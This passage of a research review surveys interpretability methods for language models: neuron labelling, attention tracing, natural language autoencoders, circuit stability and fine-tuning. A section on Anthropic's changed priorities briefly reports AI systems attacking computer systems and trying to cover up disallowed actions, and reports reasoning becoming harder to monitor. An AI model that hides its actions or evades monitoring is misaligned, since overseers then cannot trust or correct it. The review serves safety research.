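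A neuron that appears at two token positions counts as two of the 200 units. The count covers only the MLP blocks, because the attention heads keep running normally while the other neurons are held at their averages. The circuit therefore doesn't show how information about the subject reaches the verb.

Agreement is a simple behaviour, but the researchers also repeated Anthropic's test on cities and capitals with the instruct version of the model. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

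Neuron tracing uses the model's own neurons, so it requires no transcoder training and produces no error nodes. But someone still has to read the neurons, and at two minutes each, labelling 200 by hand would take almost seven hours, much longer than labelling the 55-node graph. Neuron circuits are also often inconsistent from one prompt to the next.

### Are neurons readable?

Labels are useful only if neurons have describable functions, and for several years most researchers believed they did not. Their main evidence was that many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Superposition is one possible explanation, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there are others. The explanation matters because, under superposition, the mix of things a neuron responds to may be arbitrary.

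Early measurements found few interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 Anthropic study. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing came from neurons that began responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Because that phrase does not contain "iy", someone who saw only the finished neuron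 might call its inputs unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on the cutoff below which the audit excludes activations. The figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more formal tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its MLP blocks into experts. On each token they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, those in the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range.

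They then traced which earlier neurons caused a firing and which later neurons it affected, and grouped firings with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their influence. Comparing causes and effects is a fairer test than reading top passages, because passages that look unrelated can still lead to the same computation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

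*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, makes a similar argument from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. Neuron 2760 in layer 28, for example, adds "John" in two contexts that have little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

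They answer three older objections:

- **Unrelated concepts.** A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **Changing formats.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.
- **Scattered facts.** Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

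The first result is narrow in scope. A neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once. This would be manageable in a graph for a single prompt, but a fixed label for the neuron would be incomplete.

The strongest reply so far concerns the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 per cent of its neurons, and the smallest needed 37.9 per cent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

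| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and the original test left it intact. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Choosing the strongest neurons from all layers together, instead of a fixed number in each layer, reduced the share to 12 per cent.

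A circuit can be small even in a model that uses 100,000 neurons per token, provided that the task is narrow. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues kept for verb agreement only have to make "like" more probable than "likes", with everything else set to its average. The neurons kept in the sparsity test have to predict ordinary text about as well as the full model does, including its grammar, topic and style.

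The results also don't refute the claim that most neurons have one main function. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token, each easy to describe. But nobody could examine that many by hand, so a complete account of even one prediction would require automation.

Another difficulty is that descriptions come from samples of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's rare second function may matter most in those situations, but it is hard to find in ordinary text. Goodfire gives the example of a neuron for Colorado that has a rare "Tornado" mode.

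### Tracing attention from one forward pass

Neurons, like transcoder features, describe the MLP blocks. *ACC++*, the method introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traces why attention heads attend where they do. It needs only a single run of the model on one prompt, with no corrupted prompt, transcoder or patched runs.

A head's attention score for two tokens depends on the matrix W_QK, introduced earlier. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels:

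W_QK = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Each channel matches direction u_k at the attending token with direction v_k at the earlier token, and σ_k gives the channel's strength. GPT-2 Small has 64 channels per head. ACC++ treats each combination of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate "signal". It estimates how much each signal contributes to the head's attention, then removes the largest contributors one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the graph, and the process repeats for the heads that sent them.

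The removal is calculated from the saved activations, so the model does not run again. The description "one forward pass" leaves out that calculation.

An earlier version, ACC, used raw attention scores and so included many irrelevant components. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a score of 3 and "John" a score of 1, and no other token matters. After the softmax, "Mary" gets 88 per cent of the attention. A signal that adds 2 to both scores looks important when judged by raw scores, but removing it leaves scores of 1 and −1, and "Mary" still gets 88 per cent. Removing a signal that adds 2 only to "Mary" leaves both scores at 1, and its share drops to 50 per cent. ACC++ measures the share of attention after the softmax, and its graphs are much smaller.

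| Task | Model | ACC: nodes, edges | ACC++: nodes, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 205, 639 | 85, 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123, 354 | 76, 147 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 688, 7,086 | 87, 215 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | Gemma-2-2B | 121, 806 | 8, 7 |

The circuits overlapped heavily with those found by path patching, ACDC and EAP. Removing selected signals while the model ran often affected its performance on the IOI task, even though removing them barely changed the residual stream.

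ACC++ includes an MLP block as a node when the block sends a signal, but it does not trace what caused the block's output. An attribution graph traces the MLP features but freezes attention, so it does not explain why a head attends to a particular token. For a head such as Frank's candidate gate in Qwen3-8B, ACC++ could in principle show which earlier components make it attend to the sensitive word. But the largest model in the published tests is Gemma-2-2B, at the very bottom of the mid-sized range.

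The paper also automates labelling. A language model reads the contexts in which a signal is strongest and proposes a short description, and a judge model uses the description to try to tell those contexts from random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The standard is low, since a signal passes if its description works reliably better on the strongest contexts than on random ones. The judge's median accuracy was 70, 65 and 60 per cent respectively, compared with 76 per cent in an earlier study of sparse autoencoder features. If half of the contexts were random, guessing would give 50 per cent. Most edges of the smaller graph therefore still lack a usable label in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models.

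### Giving the reading to AI agents

Goodfire's descriptions did better on a similar test. AI agents wrote them by running experiments on each neuron, and a judge model could then predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the test was fairly easy because it compared the neuron's passages with random text. A description such as "Colorado" would separate most of a neuron's passages from random ones even if the neuron responded equally to Utah.

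A harder test was to simulate the neuron. The judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, and these estimates replaced the real values. For strong firings, the simulation recovered 73 per cent of the loss that the best possible simulation could recover after the neuron was switched off. For example, if switching it off raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation recovered 0.008 of that, this one would recover about 0.006.

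Using the agents' descriptions, a model also wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but the neuron may also respond to other things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, checked whether such labels help with practical tasks. They chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the neurons' top passages, automated descriptions and lens readouts. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This result is useful for researchers who have no labelled examples.

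The price depends mainly on how many units need a description. At an assumed ten cents each, a 200-neuron circuit would cost $20 to label, while all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $46,000. Agents that run several experiments per neuron would probably cost more. Labeling neurons only as they appear in circuits therefore makes sense.

Most of these accuracy figures are for single units. Even 200 correct labels don't show how the neurons work together, so a person or agent must still propose a mechanism and test it. The chance of an error also grows with the number of labels. If each label in a five-step path had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all five would be right only 59 per cent of the time.

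Natural language autoencoders translate a whole activation into text instead of interpreting its units one by one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One takes the residual stream activation at a chosen layer and generates a description. The other, cut off at that layer, reconstructs the original vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the reconstructions came to explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

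In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the line break suggested the model was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then turned the difference between the two versions into a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it succeeded only about half the time.

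The general theme of a description is usually right, but it can include false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentioned. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, including attribution graphs.

AI agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them on a test of finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. The test measures a whole investigation instead of a single label. But the descriptions cover only what a layer contains, not which heads and neurons put it there. They could replace part of the labelling in a circuit study and suggest hypotheses to test. The researchers have released trained versions for several open models.

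### Anthropic's change of priorities

Explaining all of a model's mechanisms is no longer the main goal of the interpretability team at Anthropic, where researchers developed cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

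Part of the reason is that the original goal has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The other reasons concern urgency. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but Lindsey expects this to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know, often quickly, what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to predict how training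 will affect a model's later behaviour.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly and where it could measure progress.

Both teams judged that other work would be more useful in the near term, which doesn't show that published circuits are wrong. Finding a narrow circuit for one behaviour is also a much smaller task than producing a complete account. Researchers who study open models still face a practical risk, because these two companies produced the main public tools, Anthropic's graph software and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. If the companies invest less in such tools, new open models may go without transcoders for longer, and methods that use a model's own neurons and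 heads would become more attractive.

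## Do different prompts and methods give the same circuit?

Before researchers can compare circuits between two models, they need to know how much the circuits from repeated searches of one model overlap. Suppose a researcher finds a refusal circuit in a base model and another in its instruct version, and the two share half their parts. If two searches of the base model alone, using different prompts, also produce circuits that share only half their parts, the difference between the versions is not evidence that further training changed the mechanism.

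### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = (parts in both circuits) / (parts in at least one of them),

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Frank's comparison of top-ten lists used the same formula.

Li and Subramani found that, on average, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B shares 26 components with the circuit for another task. Another 31 appear only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other one. The overlap, measured as the shared components divided by all components in either circuit, is 26/(26 + 31 + 32), or 0.29. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 700 components, would overlap by about 0.04.

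The same calculation for Gemma 2 2B gives 20/(20 + 4 + 3), or 0.74. However, nearly all the selected components are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those, so two random sets of 23 MLP blocks would overlap by about 0.79. A fair baseline has to match the kind of component as well as the number.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani studied the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3-4B. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

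For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 examples, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP, and kept the top 10 per cent for each example. The task circuit S consists of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They repeated the procedure with MLP neurons and measured accuracy on 200 separate examples.

They then calculated three quantities. The first is reuse, which measures consistency:

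reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|,

where C_i is the circuit for example i. If C_i has 70 components and 62 of them are in S, reuse for that example is 89 per cent. Necessity is the damage beyond that from a matched random set:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the full model.

The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from removing that task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on sums by 80 points and removing one of the others lowers it by 50 on average, the gap is 30 points.

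| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across examples, but under EAP-IG, removing a task's circuit harms performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few neurons recur across examples. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as task-specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, though they needed about a tenth as many units.

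Low reuse can reflect real differences between examples rather than noisy scores. On the IOI task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from example to example.

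The 0.7-point gap also calls for caution because it depends heavily on how many MLP blocks EAP-IG selects. The addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and about 35 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Setting that many blocks to zero would ruin performance on almost any task, so the test is unlikely to find a circuit specific to addition. Too few MLP blocks remain outside these circuits to make up a matching set for the random control.

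The models do seem to have some components specific to addition. Li and Subramani used a stricter circuit, with only the components selected in every example, and removed the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit. Accuracy fell by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, however, removing the unshared components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The results are therefore good evidence that a 10 per cent cut-off gives circuits that are too coarse, but weaker evidence that models lack specialised components.

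### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often gave different circuits for the same task in the same model. Their component circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In this study, the choice of scoring method affected the result more than the choice of task. The neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.16.

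RelP's component circuits accounted for the behaviour less well than the other method's. Their necessity was only 0.11, so removing them did little more damage than removing random sets. This is surprising, because RelP's scores had matched exact patching well in several models in the earlier tests. One possible reason is that RelP selected fewer MLP blocks, and removing a whole block usually does more harm than removing a head.

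The choice of method also affects where a circuit appears to be. Both EAP-IG and RelP selected mostly components in the later layers, but EAP-IG selected more from the early layers than RelP did. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of EAP-IG scores, the circuits shifted towards the early and middle layers in every model, except for addition in the two Gemma models, where most of the top components were in the last few layers. A claim that a behaviour is located at mid-depth should therefore hold for more than one method and cut-off.

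Even a single method can find different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits. EAP has no random steps, but using different names in the IOI sentences changed its circuits.

### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They built 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. The circuits' average overlap was 0.56 across three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

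Circuits overlapped more across newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80) than across datasets drawn with repeats from the original examples. Drawing with repeats leaves out about 37 per cent of those examples on average, so the lower overlap may exaggerate how much a circuit would change with a new dataset of the same size.

Some of the variation across prompts is real. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when they used EAP's estimates, so the gradient approximation adds noise.

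Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about choosing a later year, one variant of EAP-IG produced a circuit of 10 edges and another a circuit of 28. Their overlap was 0.086 (three shared edges out of 35 in total), though the difference in size alone limited it to at most 10/28, or 0.36. The IOI circuits in the same experiment had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so low overlap between them would not be evidence that the model has several mechanisms.

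A better estimator can make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that CEAP was at least as stable as EAP-IG under resampling, with similar faithfulness. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching each template separately. Averaging over templates can mix two mechanisms into one circuit that looks stable.

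### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits all did the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and the model must repeat the target. The researchers made separate datasets from rarer and more common words, plus a mixed one, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

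Circuits found with rare words differed from those found with common words, but repeated searches with words of similar frequency also produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap between circuits was 0.385 within a frequency band and 0.366 between bands. For a given band, 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three searches. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the data from another search, its accuracy was almost unchanged.

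They also tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. In Pythia-1.4B, adding those edges to a core shared by all the bands raised accuracy by 76 points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, so the edges were useful but hardly specialised.

A combined circuit's performance depends heavily on how many datasets each edge must appear in. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five datasets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. If a model has several usable routes and each search keeps a different one, the edges common to all searches may not form a complete route.

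A test that can't detect differences would give the same results, so the researchers tried theirs on a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate tests had confirmed that the two jobs used different components. The circuits for the two jobs overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one job did not help with the other. This makes the result for the Pythia models more convincing, although copying is a simple task and all five are smaller than mid-sized.

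When methods find different circuits, one may work much better than the other. Circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60 in the Pythia models. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits were 88 to 96 per cent accurate, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size were 2 to 15 per cent accurate. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to produce a reasonably accurate circuit.

The test can also hide such failures. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five datasets by 85 points. Such a result may support a claim about which components matter, but not about how they connect.

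*CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit research, tested an EAP-IG circuit with 371 of a model's 528 components. The circuit had a perfect score in a patching test but scored only 0.35 when the toolkit set everything outside it to zero, even though it contained 70 per cent of the components.

### When the task is really several tasks

Sometimes circuits differ because the model handles similar-looking prompts in different ways. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun ranked all roughly 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B by estimated effect instead of choosing a set of them, then calculated the rank correlation between subtasks.

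With a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who searched only two-digit sums, as Li and Subramani did, might therefore find a circuit that does not represent addition in general.

But the number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 there was only one. The correlation also weights every edge equally, so thousands of edges with almost no effect can influence it more than the few that matter. Sun also acknowledges that two different circuits may carry out the same algorithm. The link between unstable circuits and uneven accuracy is suggestive, but Sun did not show that one causes the other.

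Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran a wider set of checks on a single circuit. The task was to decide whether a person or a thing should complete a sentence. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. In GPT-2 Small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit they could with at least 85 per cent faithfulness. The circuit contained 1.7 per cent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 per cent in the other models.

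Random circuits of the same size had faithfulness 86 to 94 points lower. Searches on three different samples of 500 prompt pairs gave circuits with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Replacing the values of the 20 highest-scoring edges with those from the other prompt reduced faithfulness to below 6 per cent. Doing the same with each of 100 alternative sets of 20 edges left it at 74 per cent or higher.

This last result may be less informative than it seems. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-scoring edges runs from the input to the first MLP block. If the top 20 edges include those that bring the verb into the model, replacing them removes information that any mechanism would need. That could also explain why Punzo and colleagues found no backup circuit after removing those edges. They did not test whether removing the circuit harmed unrelated tasks.

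The circuits were much less reliable when the researchers changed the task's sentences, its possible answers (from common nouns to names), or both. The table gives the accuracy of the original circuit in each case.

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both new | Full model, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
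| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

The full models could still do the task when both parts changed, so they must have used something outside the original circuits. Comparing circuits from different samples of similar prompts had not revealed this, because those circuits overlapped heavily. Qwen's circuit was the smallest and looked the most precise, but it had the lowest accuracy on new sentences.

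### What the checks cost

The table lists five checks a circuit should pass before anyone compares it with a circuit in another model. The computing times are for Qwen3-8B and are based on 1,000 prompt pairs for scoring, 200 prompts for each test and, as before, an assumed speed of 50 short prompts a second.

| Check | What to look for | Extra computing | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the prompts 100 times | average overlap above 0.8 | almost none if the scores for each prompt are saved | none |
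| Compare with 100 random sets of the same size and type | the circuit has a much larger effect | about 7 minutes | none |
| Remove the circuits of five other tasks | the task's own circuit does the most harm | about half an hour, mostly for scoring | five more sets of prompt pairs |
| Change the wording and the answers | the circuit still works wherever the full model does | a few minutes per version | new prompts |
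| Use a second method | similar parts, or circuits that work equally well on each other's prompts | a few minutes for a gradient method | none |

The threshold of 0.8 comes from Méloux and colleagues, who call it tentative. Resampling takes almost no extra compute with gradient methods because a task score is an average over prompts. A researcher can save each edge's score on each prompt (about 1.4 gigabytes for 690,000 edges) and average different samples without running the model again. Working with neurons may also add little compute, since *CircuitKIT* reports that discovery takes almost the same amount for neurons as for components.

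Search methods like ACDC take far more compute to check because every sample needs a new search. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits, or roughly ten per circuit, though their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 repeats would take about 1,000 GPU-hours for one task. Three to five repeats are more realistic, and keeping the edges found in most of them gives a better circuit than any single search.

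A circuit that fails the overlap test may still be usable. If the alternative circuits work equally well on each other's prompts, a researcher can claim that the model has a mechanism for the task, but not that it depends on one particular set of edges. The overlap between circuits from repeated searches is then the baseline for comparing models. With a baseline of 0.385, as in Pythia-1.4B, an overlap of 0.37 with another model's circuit would be no reason to think the mechanism had changed.

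With gradient methods, the main work is writing good prompts for the other tasks and for new versions of the original task. It makes sense to run all of these checks before interpreting the circuit, since they take less than an hour of computing and labelling by hand can take several hours.

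## Do circuits survive further training and fine-tuning?

Most open models change after pretraining. Developers train them to follow instructions, and users fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller, specialised dataset). Each version starts from the previous version's weights, so head 17 of layer 17 in a base model corresponds to head 17 of layer 17 in the instruct version, though the weights differ somewhat. A researcher can therefore take a list of heads or edges from one version and test it in the other, which wouldn't work for two models trained separately because their head numbers don't correspond.

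A circuit can persist in three ways. The same components may still produce the behaviour, the same connections may still link them, or the same algorithm may run in different components. On the IOI task, for example, the algorithm is to identify the repeated name, direct attention away from it and copy the other name. If a different head takes over the copying, the algorithm persists even though the components have changed.

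Whether a circuit's heads, connections and algorithm persist needs to be tested separately for each. A low overlap between two lists of heads doesn't show that the algorithm has changed, and an old set of heads may still work even if the connections between them are different.

### Changes during pretraining

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the pretraining of the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training on 300 billion tokens. They studied IOI and three other simple tasks in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

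Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main "successor" head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

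To test whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the IOI mechanism at successive checkpoints:

score = (effect of disabling the heads that perform the step) / (effect of disabling everything that could affect the same target).

If disabling the heads that write the answer lowers the logit difference by 2.1, and disabling every component that writes to the output lowers it by 3, the score is 70 per cent. In models of 160 million parameters or more, the scores were stable once the circuit had formed, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step.

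This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change. But the researchers identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, so the scores do not show that an old list of heads would still work. With a score of 50 per cent, other mechanisms could also be involved. The components changed less in the larger models, although the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training.

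Results from OLMo-2-1B are less reassuring. Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints from its training run of about 4 trillion tokens, eight from the long first stage and two from alternative versions of a short final stage. The final stage used about 51 billion tokens of curated data and a falling learning rate. They measured the IOI circuit's necessity as how much more damage removing it did than removing a matched random set. Necessity was 50 to 70 per cent for most of the first stage and 9 to 13 per cent after the final stage.

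The final stage, which used little more than 1 per cent of the training tokens, therefore changed the result of a standard circuit test. Pythia's training had no comparable switch to curated data, which may be one reason its circuits looked steadier. The final stage also raised the model's accuracy from 2 to 37 per cent on addition and from 38 to 98 per cent on the multiple-choice questions about colours.

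Necessity may have fallen because the circuit that was removed contained less of the IOI mechanism, and not necessarily because the model adopted a new one. Li and Subramani extracted a new circuit at each checkpoint and included only components that ranked highly in at least 95 per cent of the examples. On the IOI task, fewer components met this condition after the final stage. In circuits built from each example's top 10 per cent of components, reuse fell from 19–26 per cent to 7 per cent. OLMo-2-1B also has only 272 components, so removing the random sets used for comparison can itself do a lot of damage.

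### Fine-tuning that strengthens a circuit

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of whether an old circuit survives in new versions of a model. It studies entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "the apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the".

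The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original Llama-7B and ran the same heads in three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat's developers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, while FLoat's training changed all the weights. For each test, the researchers set every head outside the circuit to its average output and left all the MLP blocks in place. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

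| Model | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0 or 1 per cent, so the old heads were clearly still important. However, the old circuit's faithfulness of 0.89 overstates how complete it is. Goat is 16 points more accurate than Llama, but the 72 heads reproduce only 7 of those points, so most of the improvement depends on other heads.

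When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. The overlap between the old and new circuits is therefore at most 72/175, or 0.41. The old heads alone still gave 88 or 89 per cent of full performance, so the low overlap does not by itself show that fine-tuning replaced the mechanism.

The researchers also tested what the heads do by copying their outputs from one prompt into another. Suppose prompt A asks about the third box in its list and prompt B asks about the first box in its own list. If a group of heads carries the position of the correct box, copying its outputs from A into B should make the model name the third object in B's list. If the group carries the object itself, the model should name the object from A. These tests showed that two groups of heads carry the position and a later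 group fetches the object. The groups had the same functions in all four models.

Finally, they copied head outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama while all the models read the same prompt. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Llama could use these outputs without translation, which suggests that fine-tuning left the models' internal formats largely compatible. Together with the swaps, this is strong evidence that the models use the same algorithm, though only for one task and one original model. Because the tests kept every MLP block, they can't show whether fine-tuning changed what those blocks do.

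### Fine-tuning that teaches a new task

Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning may work differently when a model starts out bad at a task. They trained Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem and repeated part of the experiment on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 16 to 93 per cent on number sequences and from 19 to 93 per cent on least common multiples.

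They used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5 per cent of the edges before training and at each of ten checkpoints. To compare nodes with edges, they calculated

change rate = (1/n) Σ (number changed since the previous checkpoint / number in the initial circuit).

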